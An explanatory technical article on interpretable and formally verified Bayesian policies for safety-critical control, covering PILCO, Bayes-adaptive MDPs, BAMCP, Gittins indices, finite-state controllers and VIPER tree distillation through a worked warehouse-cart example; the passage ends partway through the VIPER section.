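# Interpretable and formally verified Bayesian policies for safety-critical control

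## What is a Bayesian policy, and what does it mean to read or verify one?

In control engineering and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each situation a system can be in. A policy is Bayesian if its designers derived it from a probability distribution over what they do not know about the system, or if it uses such a distribution while it runs. These policies appeal to engineers who have little data and can tolerate few mistakes. In safety-critical fields such as driving and medicine, people want a policy to be interpretable, so that they can inspect it before anyone relies on it. They also want it formally verified, which means proving mathematically that it meets a precisely stated requirement. The subject is difficult mostly because the proof needs a model of the system, and a Bayesian learner has only a distribution over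 models.

### A cart on a ramp

For example, suppose a warehouse cart is on a ramp of four cells: a pit at the bottom, then the start, a middle cell, and a dock at the top. On each move the cart takes one of two lanes and either climbs one cell or slides back one. Years of records support a slide probability of 0.15 in the old lane, but the new lane's slide probability, q, is unknown. The cart has four moves to reach the dock and must stay out of the pit.

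This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states (the cells), actions (the lanes), transition probabilities and rewards (say, 1 for reaching the dock). The next state depends only on the current state and action. "Always take the old lane" is a policy for this MDP.

To learn about q, the engineers start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what they assume before seeing data. In this example, the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. They run eight test moves in the new lane and see one slide. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of those data under each value of q and rescales the result to give the posterior, which here has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.12. Averaging over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of the next observation. Under it, the next move slides with probability 0.2.

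There are two kinds of uncertainty here. Even someone who knew q exactly could not predict whether the next move will end in a slide. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system itself. The spread of 0.12 around the mean is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about q, and a thousand more tests would reduce it to about 0.01.

Most machines have continuous states, and a single unknown number is not enough to model them. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over whole functions, for instance over all the ways in which position and motor command might determine the next position. Given training inputs with outcomes y, its posterior at a new input x has mean k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x), where K holds the covariances among the training inputs, k(x) those between x and the training inputs, and σ² is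 the noise variance. For a given covariance function and noise level, the variance depends only on x and the training inputs, not on the outcomes y. Work on GP control separates uncertainty about the model from uncertainty due to noise. *PIPPS* (2019) has one variance for the model, which is large where data are missing, and another for learned noise, which may differ from the real observation noise.

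A Bayesian neural network (BNN) serves a similar purpose, but it has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Each draw of the weights gives a different network. The exact posterior is impractical to compute for networks of useful size, so practitioners usually fit a simpler distribution that approximates it.

### Four things that go by the name

Researchers use the term "Bayesian policy" for several different objects. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) distinguished methods that put the prior on the parameters of the Markov model from methods that put it on the value function or the policy class. A finer division helps with reading and verifying policies.

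PILCO is the standard example of a method that learns a fixed policy from an uncertain model. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes it in detail. PILCO first applies random control signals and records the resulting state transitions. It fits a Gaussian process (GP) to these transitions, predicts the distribution of the state at each of the next T steps under the current policy, and adds up the expected cost over those steps. It then adjusts the policy's parameters θ by gradient descent on that sum, runs the improved policy on the real system, and repeats with the new data. PILCO uses a GP because many transition functions can fit a small data set. A single deterministic model represents only one of them and gives no measure of its uncertainty, even far from the data, where its predictions are close to arbitrary.

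The finished policy is an ordinary function from states to controls and contains no posterior. In the experiments, it is either a linear rule or a network of radial basis functions. A reader would therefore inspect that function, which in the linear case consists of a matrix and an offset. A BNN can replace the GP as the dynamics model in the same scheme.

Verifying a policy takes more work than reading it, because the verifier must analyze the policy together with a model of the system it controls. PILCO treats model uncertainty as noise. For the cart on the new lane, this means drawing a new q at every move, which gives a success probability of 0.742. If q is instead a single unknown number that stays fixed throughout the run, the probability is 0.738. The difference is tiny here, but the two models are different, and the verifier has to choose one. PILCO's own predictions cannot serve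 as the proof, because they replace each predicted distribution with a Gaussian. Deisenroth and colleagues note that one of their two methods for doing this can produce distributions that are too narrow.

**A policy with random weights.** Here the posterior is over the policy's own weights. Suppose a BNN chooses the lane from camera images, using weights drawn from that posterior. Reading this policy would mean understanding a distribution over networks, each of which is already hard to read. A verifier would have to cover every weight vector that the controller may draw, or restrict the draws. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, describe a way to restrict them. Their method searches for a set of weights from which every trajectory is safe, and the controller rejects any sample outside that set.

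**A policy that updates a belief.** The agent chooses its action based on its belief, which is its current posterior. Under a simple rule, the cart would take the new lane once the mean of q falls below 0.15. If another cart reported four more clean moves there, the mean would fall to 2/14, or about 0.143, and the first cart would switch lanes. Without such reports, it would never try the new lane and so would learn nothing about it. A planner can account for the value of trying the lane if it treats the cell and belief together as the state. This construction is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

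Reading such a policy requires the rule, the prior and the update, because the policy can choose different actions in the same cell on different days. Verifying it requires knowing which beliefs can arise. For the cart, each belief is a pair of counts, so the beliefs are easy to list. A recurrent neural network stores its history in a vector of hidden values, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats this case as an open problem. Standard methods cover the reachable hidden states with a larger set that may include states no real history produces, so the verifier can report failures that cannot occur.

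Posterior sampling, the algorithm in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), draws one MDP from the posterior at the start of each episode, computes the best policy for that MDP, and follows it until the episode ends. Its inventor called it Bayesian dynamic programming. According to *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016), later researchers renamed it to distinguish it from the Bayes-optimal solution, which comes from dynamic programming over beliefs.

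With the posterior above, the cart would draw a q below 0.15, and so take the new lane, in about 40% of episodes. If the true q were 0.3, its chance of success in those episodes would be 0.59, compared with 0.81 in the old lane. This behaviour is reasonable for a system that has to learn quickly and can tolerate failures. But a reader who inspects the policy used in one episode learns little about the policy used in the next, and a verifier has to model the random choice of policy as well as the system.

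### What it means to read a policy

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretability, a passive quality of the model itself, from explainability, an active, external operation that gives insight into the model, usually after training. The explained model may remain a black box. For example, a heat map over the cart's camera image is an explanation, while "Take the old lane unless the mean of q is below 0.15" is an interpretable policy.

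They also give two tests for this quality. A model is simulatable if a person can carry out its inner working, and decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense. A model's class alone does not determine whether it passes. A very deep decision tree fails the first test, while a neural network with a handful of hidden units may pass it. A linear rule on heavily engineered features fails the second. Glanois and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning, the inputs and the transition and reward models need to be intelligible as well as the decision rule. This matters for Bayesian policies because a readable rule does not make a policy intelligible if the rule's input is an unreadable posterior.

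The distinction matters in practice because explanations can be wrong about the policy they describe. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, cite this as a reason to prefer policies that people can read directly. They also note that trees that imitate a neural policy often grow too large for a person to understand. The field had no agreed definition of an interpretable policy and no way to compare the interpretability of different kinds of policy, such as a tree and a program, though researchers in machine learning more broadly had tried user studies and measures such as the time a person needs to compute a model's output.

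### What it means to verify one

Verification starts with a requirement that leaves no room for interpretation. The cart's task is a reach-avoid specification: reach a goal set within a time limit without entering an unsafe set. Temporal logics express this and much else. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines simple true-or-false statements about a state with operators for time. In the notation that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain, the formula

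□¬pit ∧ ◇dock

requires that the cart is never in the pit (□ stands for "always", ¬ for "not") and that it eventually reaches the dock (◇). Each trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not. LTL can also express endless duties, such as visiting two offices again and again, for which a reach-avoid specification has no room.

No policy can promise the cart's formula outright, since every lane has slides. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a threshold on the probability instead:

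P≥0.8 [ ¬pit U≤4 dock ]

A property to verify might be that, with probability at least 0.8, the cart reaches the dock within four moves and stays out of the pit until then. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives a typical example, checking whether an agent's probability of reaching the unsafe area within 10 steps is below 5%. Checking such a property for an MDP starts with fixing the policy, which removes all choices and leaves a Markov chain. The formula expressing the property is interpreted on that chain, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) explains.

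The cart succeeds if it climbs twice in a row, or if it climbs, slides back and then climbs twice. With slide probability s, its probability of success is therefore (1−s)² + s(1−s)³. In the old lane this is 0.815, so the policy "always take the old lane" satisfies the formula. In the new lane it is 0.883 if q is 0.1 and 0.593 if q is 0.3. We can't say whether "always take the new lane" satisfies the formula until we choose a value of q or decide how to use the whole posterior.

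Larger systems need verification algorithms. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. Safety depends on soundness. Suppose a method cannot compute the cart's 0.815 and proves only that the value is at least 0.78. This bound is sound because it does not overstate the model's safety, but it is too low to certify the policy, even though the policy meets the requirement. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) computes lower bounds of this kind on reach-avoid probabilities for BNN models.

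Exact verification can be much slower than approximate verification. Marzari and colleagues report results for three methods of finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output in VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. The exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds with no errors, and a probabilistic one found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Verifiers that are sound in theory can also be unsound in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that some verifiers rely on solvers whose heuristics may break soundness.

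Verification proofs also differ in how much of a policy's behaviour they cover. Marzari and colleagues divide the field into step-wise and multi-step methods. A step-wise method checks whether any input in a given set, such as all sensor readings within some distance of a given one, leads the policy to an unsafe action. In their example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must not choose "forward" for any reading within the noise. This check involves only the network, not a model of the environment, so off-the-shelf tools can do it. One common approach computes a region that contains every possible output. The survey defines a violation as this whole region being unsafe, but a proof of safety needs the stricter condition that no part of it is unsafe.

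A multi-step method checks whether any trajectory from a set of starting states enters the unsafe set, which requires a model of the dynamics. On the ramp, a step-wise proof could correctly establish that the cart picks the old lane for every plausible sensor reading. Each of those decisions would be the best available, yet the cart would still have a 17% probability of ending up in the pit within four moves. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. They regard step-wise tools as the most mature and the multi-step problem as much harder, partly because the state space grows so fast. They add that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Bayesian policies are designed for systems that don't meet this assumption.

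### Does Bayesian inference bring interpretability and safety?

Zhou and colleagues list interpretability and safety among the advantages of Bayesian inference over a black-box network, and attribute both to uncertainty quantification. In their comparison of methods, they rate model-free reinforcement learning "Poor" on interpretability and most Bayesian methods, including Bayesian neural networks, "Good".

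The interpretability half of the claim fails under the definitions above. Zhou and colleagues use one word for both the clarity of a method's mechanism and the intelligibility of its results, then award the rating because the methods quantify the uncertainty of the policy or of some part of it. An error bar on an output is useful, but it does not help anyone follow how the network produced that output. Judged by simulatability, a BNN is harder to read than an ordinary network of the same size because each weight is a distribution. When a Bayesian policy is readable, as PILCO's linear controllers are, it is because of the policy's form.

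The review is more cautious about safety than its abstract. It states that after uncertainty quantification "safety of policy is still unknown", and its ratings are consistent with this. Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing informative experiments, is rated "Excellent" because of the safe sets that researchers build with it. BNNs are rated "Good" only in combination with other safety methods, such as barrier functions, which certify that a system stays inside a safe region. In each case the proof comes from a separate construction that takes the posterior as input. The posterior is useful, as the comparison with overconfident deterministic models shows, but it can also mislead, because a GP's variance depends on where the data lie and would be just as low near the data if the model were wrong there.

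After eight test moves, the cart's posterior probability that "always take the new lane" meets the 0.8 requirement is roughly 44%. That is a good reason to stay in the old lane, but the figure reflects what the engineers know and would change with a different prior.

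## Can a policy that acts on its own beliefs be made readable?

A Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) makes the belief part of the state, so the cart's planner can account for what it would learn from a move in the new lane. The best policy then has a precise definition, but it covers far more situations than anyone could read through.

### The belief as part of the state

Each state of a BAMDP is a pair (s, b) of the physical state s and the current belief b about the unknown transition probabilities. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, call this pair a hyper-state. When the agent takes action a and arrives in s′, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′. To find the probability of each s′, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, average the unknown transition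 function P over the belief:

P⁺(s′ | s, b, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, a) b(P) dP

This is the posterior predictive distribution from the cart example. It has no unknowns left in it, so the BAMDP is a fully specified MDP even though the agent does not know which MDP it is really in. The standard Bellman equation therefore applies:

V*(s, b) = max over a of Σ P⁺(s′ | s, b, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′, b′) ]

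The sum runs over the possible next states, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy that takes the maximising action in every hyper-state is called Bayes-optimal. It needs no separate incentive to explore. Because b′ appears on the right-hand side, an action that earns little now can still have the highest value if it leads to a belief that allows better choices later. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that such work usually assumes the reward function is known and maintains a posterior only over the transitions.

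A policy that ignores its belief can perform much worse than one that uses it. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely candidate answers, one of which is right. A policy that depends only on the current state gets an average reward of at most 1/4, while a policy that rules out each wrong answer after trying it gets 1.

When the system has finitely many states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, and the belief is a set of counters c(s, a, s′), one for each state, action and possible next state. The prior sets their starting values, and each observed transition adds one to its counter. The predictive probability of s′ is its counter divided by the total for that state and action. The cart's uniform prior is the two-outcome case, with both counters starting at 1. After seven climbs and one slide, the counters are 8 and 2, which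 gives the slide probability of 0.2.

Even so, the number of beliefs grows quickly. A system with two states and two actions needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 counters, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Twenty observations can be spread over eight counters in C(27,7) = 888,030 ways. This is an upper bound, because each move must start where the previous one ended, which rules out some combinations. Storing whole histories would be far worse, since there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, of them. But a policy table for this two-state system would still have hundreds of thousands of rows, too many for a person to inspect.

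### A planner with no table to read

Guez, Silver and Dayan's algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), never builds the table. It plans only from the hyper-state the agent is in, by simulating possible futures and storing the results in a search tree. Each simulation starts by drawing one complete MDP from the current posterior. It then moves down the tree, and at each node it picks the action with the highest value of

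Q(s, h, a) + c √( log N(s, h) / N(s, h, a) )

where h is the history so far, Q is the average return of earlier simulations that took this action here, and N counts visits. The square root favours actions that the search has rarely tried, with c setting how strongly. The drawn MDP supplies the next state. On reaching a new node, the simulation adds it to the tree, plays out the rest of the episode with a simpler policy, and updates the averages along its path. When the time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes what really happens, updates its posterior and starts again.

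BAMCP does not update beliefs inside the tree, and Guez and colleagues prove that this does not change the result. A drawn model in which some outcome is likely will reach the node after that outcome more often than other models do, so the models that pass through a node already have the distribution that Bayes' rule would give there. The algorithm also draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. With enough simulations, its values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, up to a chosen numerical precision. In the 2012 experiments, it collected an average reward of 965 in that maze, compared with 818 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Hau and Abate have since extended it to tasks written in temporal logic.

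The agent stores a posterior and a search procedure, neither of which contains a list of actions, so the only way to learn what it would do under a given belief is to run the search for that belief. The answer may vary between runs because the simulations are random. Guez and colleagues ran BAMCP 50 times on each of a range of beliefs and recorded how often it made the right decision. It converged slowly where two actions were almost equally good, in one case with values of 10.088 and 10.084. Mistakes there barely reduce the expected return, but they mean that a record of the agent's decisions reflects sampling noise as well as the policy.

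### An example small enough to solve

Some Bayes-optimal policies are short once someone has computed them. Suppose an agent has four steps and two actions. One action succeeds with a known probability of 0.6. The other succeeds with an unknown probability θ, which has a uniform prior, so its estimated success rate is 0.5. The objective is to maximize the number of successes.

A planner that uses only the estimates would choose the known action all four times, for an expected 2.4 successes. Working backwards from the last step gives the best policy. The table shows each belief the agent can reach while still using the unknown action. It compares the expected successes from trying that action once more and then choosing optimally with the expected successes from using the known action for all remaining steps.

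| Results of the unknown action so far | Steps left | Estimated success rate | Try it again | Known action from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.500 | 2.433 | 2.400 |
| failure | 3 | 0.333 | 1.533 | 1.800 |
| success | 3 | 0.667 | 2.067 | 1.800 |
| success, failure | 2 | 0.500 | 1.100 | 1.200 |
| success, success | 2 | 0.750 | 1.500 | 1.200 |
| success, success, failure | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
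| success, success, success | 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 + 0.200 | 0.600 |

The first row follows from the next two. The unknown action is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 1 + 2.067, or fail, which leaves 1.8. The average is 2.433, so the agent should try the unknown action first even though its estimated success rate is lower. Success raises that estimate to 2/3 with three steps left, while failure uses up only one step before the agent switches to the known action.

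With only three steps, the agent has less time to benefit if the unknown action turns out well. Trying that action first is then worth 1.783, compared with 1.800 for the known action, so the agent should not try it.

A complete table for the four-step problem has 20 entries, one for each combination of steps taken, successes and failures, but one sentence can describe the whole policy: use the unknown action until it first fails, then use the known one. After two successes and a failure, the actions tie, so switching to the known one is still optimal. How well this policy performs for each particular θ is a separate question that belongs with safety certificates.

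However, this one-sentence rule is no longer optimal with five steps. After two successes and then a failure, the agent should try the unknown action once more, because that raises the expected number of successes in the last two steps from 1.20 to 1.24. The optimal rule is to give up on the unknown action after the first failure if it comes in the first two tries, and otherwise after the second failure. People can still read that rule, but each extra step may add another exception, even in a problem with one physical state and one unknown number. Larger problems need a systematic way to find a short description, if one exists.

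### Index rules

One way to shorten a policy is to give each action a number and always take the action with the highest number. The statistician John Gittins found such a number for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown and unrelated rewards. The Gittins index of an action is the guaranteed reward per step that would be as attractive as starting to use the action with the freedom to stop at any time. It depends only on the belief about that action and the discount factor, so a program can compute it in advance for every pair of counts.

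The same idea works in the four-step example, with the number of steps left replacing the discount factor. An untried action with a uniform prior has an index of 0.500 with one step left, 0.556 with two, 0.591 with three and 0.616 with four. The known action's 0.6 lies between the last two numbers, so the best first move changes when the agent gains a fourth step.

Guez and colleagues checked their planner against Gittins indices on a problem with an unusually readable optimal policy. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can take a certain reward of 0.5 or try an action that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability. With a uniform prior, the Bayes-optimal rule over the range of beliefs they tabulated is to try the uncertain action as long as its failures exceed its successes by no more than one, or by no more than two once it has succeeded five times. A person could apply this rule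 by hand. A bandit with a prior is a BAMDP with a single physical state, so the rule is a readable policy for a BAMDP.

The method rarely extends beyond bandits. Gittins's result requires that an action's state changes only when the agent uses that action, and that using it reveals nothing about the other actions. The cart problem doesn't meet this requirement, because a move in either lane changes the cell from which both lanes continue. The theorem also requires discounting over an infinite horizon. The finite-horizon version above works because only one of the two actions is uncertain.

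The index is also harder to interpret than it looks. For an action with 16 successes and 18 failures and a uniform prior, the estimated success rate is 0.472 and the index is 0.504. The difference is the value of what the agent may still learn. A reader can easily compare 0.504 with 0.5, but the index alone does not show how much of it comes from the estimate and how much from the uncertainty. In the terms of Glanois and colleagues, the comparison is simulatable, but the calculation behind it is not.

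### Decision boundaries in belief space

If a belief has few enough dimensions, a designer can draw the policy as a map. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) does this for medical decisions with INTERPOLE, a method for describing how doctors behave. Its only inputs are recorded sequences of actions and observations and a list of hidden states that doctors already use, such as stages of a disease. From these it produces a model of how the doctor's belief about the patient changes with each observation, and a map from beliefs to actions.

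The map has one reference point μₐ for each action a. The probability of choosing a under belief b is proportional to

exp( −η ‖b − μₐ‖² )

so the doctor most often takes the action whose reference point lies closest to the current belief. Straight lines halfway between reference points divide the belief space into regions, and η determines how sharply behaviour changes at a line. The algorithm fits the belief updates and the reference points together, by alternately estimating the hidden states and improving the parameters. It does not assume that the doctor's beliefs are accurate or that the decisions are optimal.

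Hüyük and colleagues applied INTERPOLE to 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's disease database. At each six-monthly visit, doctors decided whether to order an MRI scan. The model has three hidden states (normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia), so each belief is a point in a triangle and each patient's history is a path through it. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy would have strongly recommended one. A scan at the third visit then made impairment almost certain. The researchers found this pattern of apparently late diagnosis in 6.5% of patients. They also judged that 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the belief by much.

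These findings depend on how well the fitted policy matches the doctors, and the match is modest. INTERPOLE scored 0.60 at predicting who would get a scan, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A recurrent network scored 0.61, so INTERPOLE predicted almost as well while being readable, but both models miss much of what drove the decisions. A visit that looks like a mistake on the map may reflect something the doctor knew that wasn't in the data.

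A simulation gave stronger evidence for the method. It used an artificial doctor who underestimated how often a test misses the disease and who declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. INTERPOLE recovered the 90% threshold. A competing method, which first estimated how the test really works and then assumed the doctor knew this, produced similar behaviour but put the threshold at about 70%. Two descriptions of a policy can therefore match the same actions but differ on the belief that triggered them.

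INTERPOLE's beliefs are about the patient's hidden state, so these tests cover partially observable problems. In a BAMDP the belief is about how the system works, which is harder to draw. The belief in the four-step example is still easy to draw, because the counts of successes and failures form a grid on which one can mark where to stop. The system with two states and two actions would need eight axes.

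### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller replaces the belief with a few memory nodes, only as many as the policy needs. Given the current node and the latest observation, one table determines the action and another determines the next node. The four-step policy needs two nodes. In the first, the agent uses the unknown action and stays there as long as that action succeeds. After a failure, it moves to the second node and uses the known action from then on. A reader can follow this controller without knowing about uniform priors or posterior means.

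*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty et al., 2024) extracts such controllers from policies already computed by another program. It adapts L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata. The algorithm records in a lookup table which action the policy takes after short sequences of observations, then groups the sequences after which the policy behaves identically. Each group becomes a memory node. The algorithm then compares the resulting controller with the original policy, adds any sequence on which they disagree to the table, and repeats until the two agree.

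The running example is a robot in a two-by-two grid that cannot tell the two left-hand cells apart and has to reach the lower-right cell. The learned controller moves right from either left-hand cell and down from the upper-right one. On larger problems, the algorithm produced controllers with between 1 and 64 nodes. More than 80% had fewer than ten nodes, and in one case a 12-node controller replaced 4,517 belief states.

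The original policy is often incomplete because the program that computed it stopped exploring at some depth. Bork and colleagues tried two ways of filling the gaps. One chooses at random among the actions that the controller already takes for the same observation, and the other chooses whichever actions make the controller smallest. In a grid where a robot must avoid holes, the original policy succeeded with probability 0.75. Random filling produced a six-node controller that succeeded with probability 0.90, while the second method produced a three-node controller that succeeded with probability 0.67. Simplifying a policy can therefore make it better or worse, so a reader should know whether the controller reproduces the original or replaces part of it.

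In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent neural network by trial and error, then fit a controller to its recorded behaviour. In their preferred variant, a second network has to pass all its memory through a fixed number of discrete nodes, so the user chooses the controller's size in advance. They can compute the controller's performance exactly, because the controller and the POMDP together form an ordinary Markov chain, but they can only estimate the recurrent network's performance from simulations.

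A controller with three nodes kept most of the network's performance. In a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, it reached its goal with probability 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the network and 0.58 for the controller from a leading conventional solver. The conventional solver did better on one of the smaller problems.

Bork and colleagues argue from the size of their controllers that they are generally readable, and this is plausible for the small ones. But the number of nodes is a poor measure of readability by itself, since the action table has an entry for each combination of node and observation. The pursuit problem has 158,000 observations, so a three-node controller can have up to 474,000 entries. The controller's memory is easy to understand, but a table that large makes its choice of action hard to follow. Compressing the table is a separate task, for which researchers often use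 decision trees.

Both groups tested their methods on POMDPs with known models. In principle, a BAMDP is also a POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state is the model itself and never changes. The methods need a finite number of hidden states, so they could apply if the agent's prior covers a finite list of candidate models, but not if θ can be any number between 0 and 1.

Hudák and colleagues come closest to the BAMDP case with hidden-model POMDPs, in which one controller must work for every model in a finite set. This setting has no prior, and the controller is scored on its worst model. Their findings suggest that uncertainty about the model makes compression harder. On one problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When the researchers let the second network keep continuous memory instead of discrete nodes, it matched the original again, so the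 restriction to discrete nodes had caused the loss.

In the simple example, longer learning problems also need more memory. The exact policy for the five-step problem needs four nodes instead of two. But the two-node controller still achieves 3.080 successes on that problem, compared with an optimal 3.087, so someone who can accept a loss of 0.007 can keep the shorter rule.

### Logical rules fitted to a planner

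A planner such as BAMCP leaves a record of its beliefs and decisions, even though it has no policy table to extract rules from. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli take such records from Monte-Carlo planners for POMDPs and fit logical rules over beliefs to them. A person proposes the form of a rule and leaves its thresholds open, and a solver looks for thresholds that make the rule agree with as many recorded decisions as possible.

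In the four-step example, no rule of the form "use the unknown action if its estimated success rate is at least x" reproduces the optimal policy. The agent should use the unknown action at the start, when the estimate is 0.5, and avoid it after a success and a failure, when the estimate is again 0.5 but only two steps remain. A rule that also refers to the number of steps left can make both decisions correctly.

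A decision that breaks the fitted rule may be a sampling error by the planner, as in the near-ties that Guez and colleagues observed, or it may show that the person who proposed the rule left out something that matters. Running the planner again with more simulations helps to tell these apart, since sampling errors should become rarer. The approach depends on someone who already has a good idea of what the policy is doing, and the fitted rule describes only the recorded beliefs. It does not require a POMDP, since the posterior in a BAMDP could also supply the inputs, but a belief with hundreds of counters would first have to be reduced to a few meaningful summaries.

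### Beliefs inside a trained network

Some agents never compute a posterior explicitly. In memory-based meta-learning, researchers train a recurrent network on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it learns to adapt within each task. In theory, a network that fully optimises this objective acts Bayes-optimally, with the distribution of tasks as its prior. If so, its hidden state should contain something equivalent to the counts, which someone inspecting the network might be able to recover.

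*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, which are small BAMDPs. The exact solution is available for every task. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare the agents' internal states, the researchers fed both the same inputs and trained a small network to translate one agent's state into the other's. They then measured how far the translated state was from the real one and how much the outputs changed when they used the translation.

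Translating from the recurrent network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but the reverse direction often gave wrong outputs. A likely explanation, according to Mikulik and colleagues, is that the network may distinguish between sequences such as heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads, which the Bayes-optimal agent treats as the same because each has two heads and one tail. Several network states would then correspond to one belief, so the belief alone would not be enough to determine which state the network was in.

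In a control experiment, untrained networks also showed low state error on the bandit tasks. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map every input history to a different internal state, so a flexible translator can recover almost any summary of the history from that state, including the correct counts. Finding a belief in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. A convincing test must also show that the recovered belief produces the right actions.

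This check requires a known Bayes-optimal agent for comparison, which complex tasks don't have. It may also be the wrong comparison for a safety-critical system. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 follow-up, points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards both risk and ambiguity, and describes changes to the training that make agents sensitive to both. Such agents act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and a reader who looked only for Bayes-optimal counts could miss the quantity behind that behaviour.

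### Can a reader follow a rule whose inputs are beliefs?

Glanois and colleagues require a readable policy to have intelligible inputs as well as an intelligible rule. A belief is intelligible if the reader understands what it stands for and can work out how the next observation will change it. Counts of successes and failures easily meet this standard. Probabilities of three familiar disease stages seem to meet it too, at least for specialists. Hüyük and colleagues showed nine clinicians the same patient's history in different forms, and all nine preferred the path of beliefs to the raw list of tests and results. Seven also preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description of the policy. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and clinicians who prefer a description may still be unable to predict the next decision from it.

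A readable rule has to include the spread of the belief or the amount of data behind it, because the mean alone does not determine the best action. In the four-step example, suppose the agent had already seen the unknown action succeed once and fail once before its four steps began. Its estimate for that action would still be 0.5, but trying it would now be worth 2.343, less than the 2.400 from the known action. The agent without those observations has the same estimate and the same time left, but it should try the unknown action because it has more to learn.

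Beliefs are harder to check when the unknown quantities are connected. Guez and colleagues also ran BAMCP on an infinite grid in which each row and each column has its own unknown parameter, and the chance of a reward in a cell is the product of the two. An empty cell is evidence against both its row and its column, so it changes what the agent expects in every other cell of both. The update has no simple formula, and they had to approximate it by random sampling. A rule such as "go towards the most promising column" would be easy to read, but nobody could check by hand whether the agent had identified that column correctly.

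Controllers avoid this difficulty by replacing beliefs with events. A condition such as "until it first fails" is easier to follow than any statement about a posterior. But the event-based rule omits the prior and the horizon, and it is right only for particular values of both. In the infinite grid, Guez and colleagues gave one agent the correct prior and another a prior with the row and column parameters swapped, and the second agent collected fewer rewards. A reader who sees only the event-based rule cannot detect such an error. The designer should therefore state the prior and the horizon next to the rule, so that others can judge whether they fit the system in which it will run.

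## Can a readable policy be learned directly from a Bayesian model?

A fixed policy, such as one of PILCO's linear rules, does not update a belief, so the posterior matters only during the policy search. PILCO searches by gradient descent, which needs a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters. Decision trees and lists of if–then rules jump from one action to another, so they need a different method. Designers can either train a complex policy and then distil it, by training a simple policy to imitate it, or search the readable policies directly and score each one on a model.

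### Distilling a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which distils a neural network into a decision tree. VIPER needs a trained policy as the teacher, along with the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards, and V(s) is the same quantity when the teacher also chooses the first action. The algorithm repeats four steps:

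1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The teacher is the current policy in the first round, and the latest tree is in later rounds.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the loss from the worst possible action.
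4. Fit a tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

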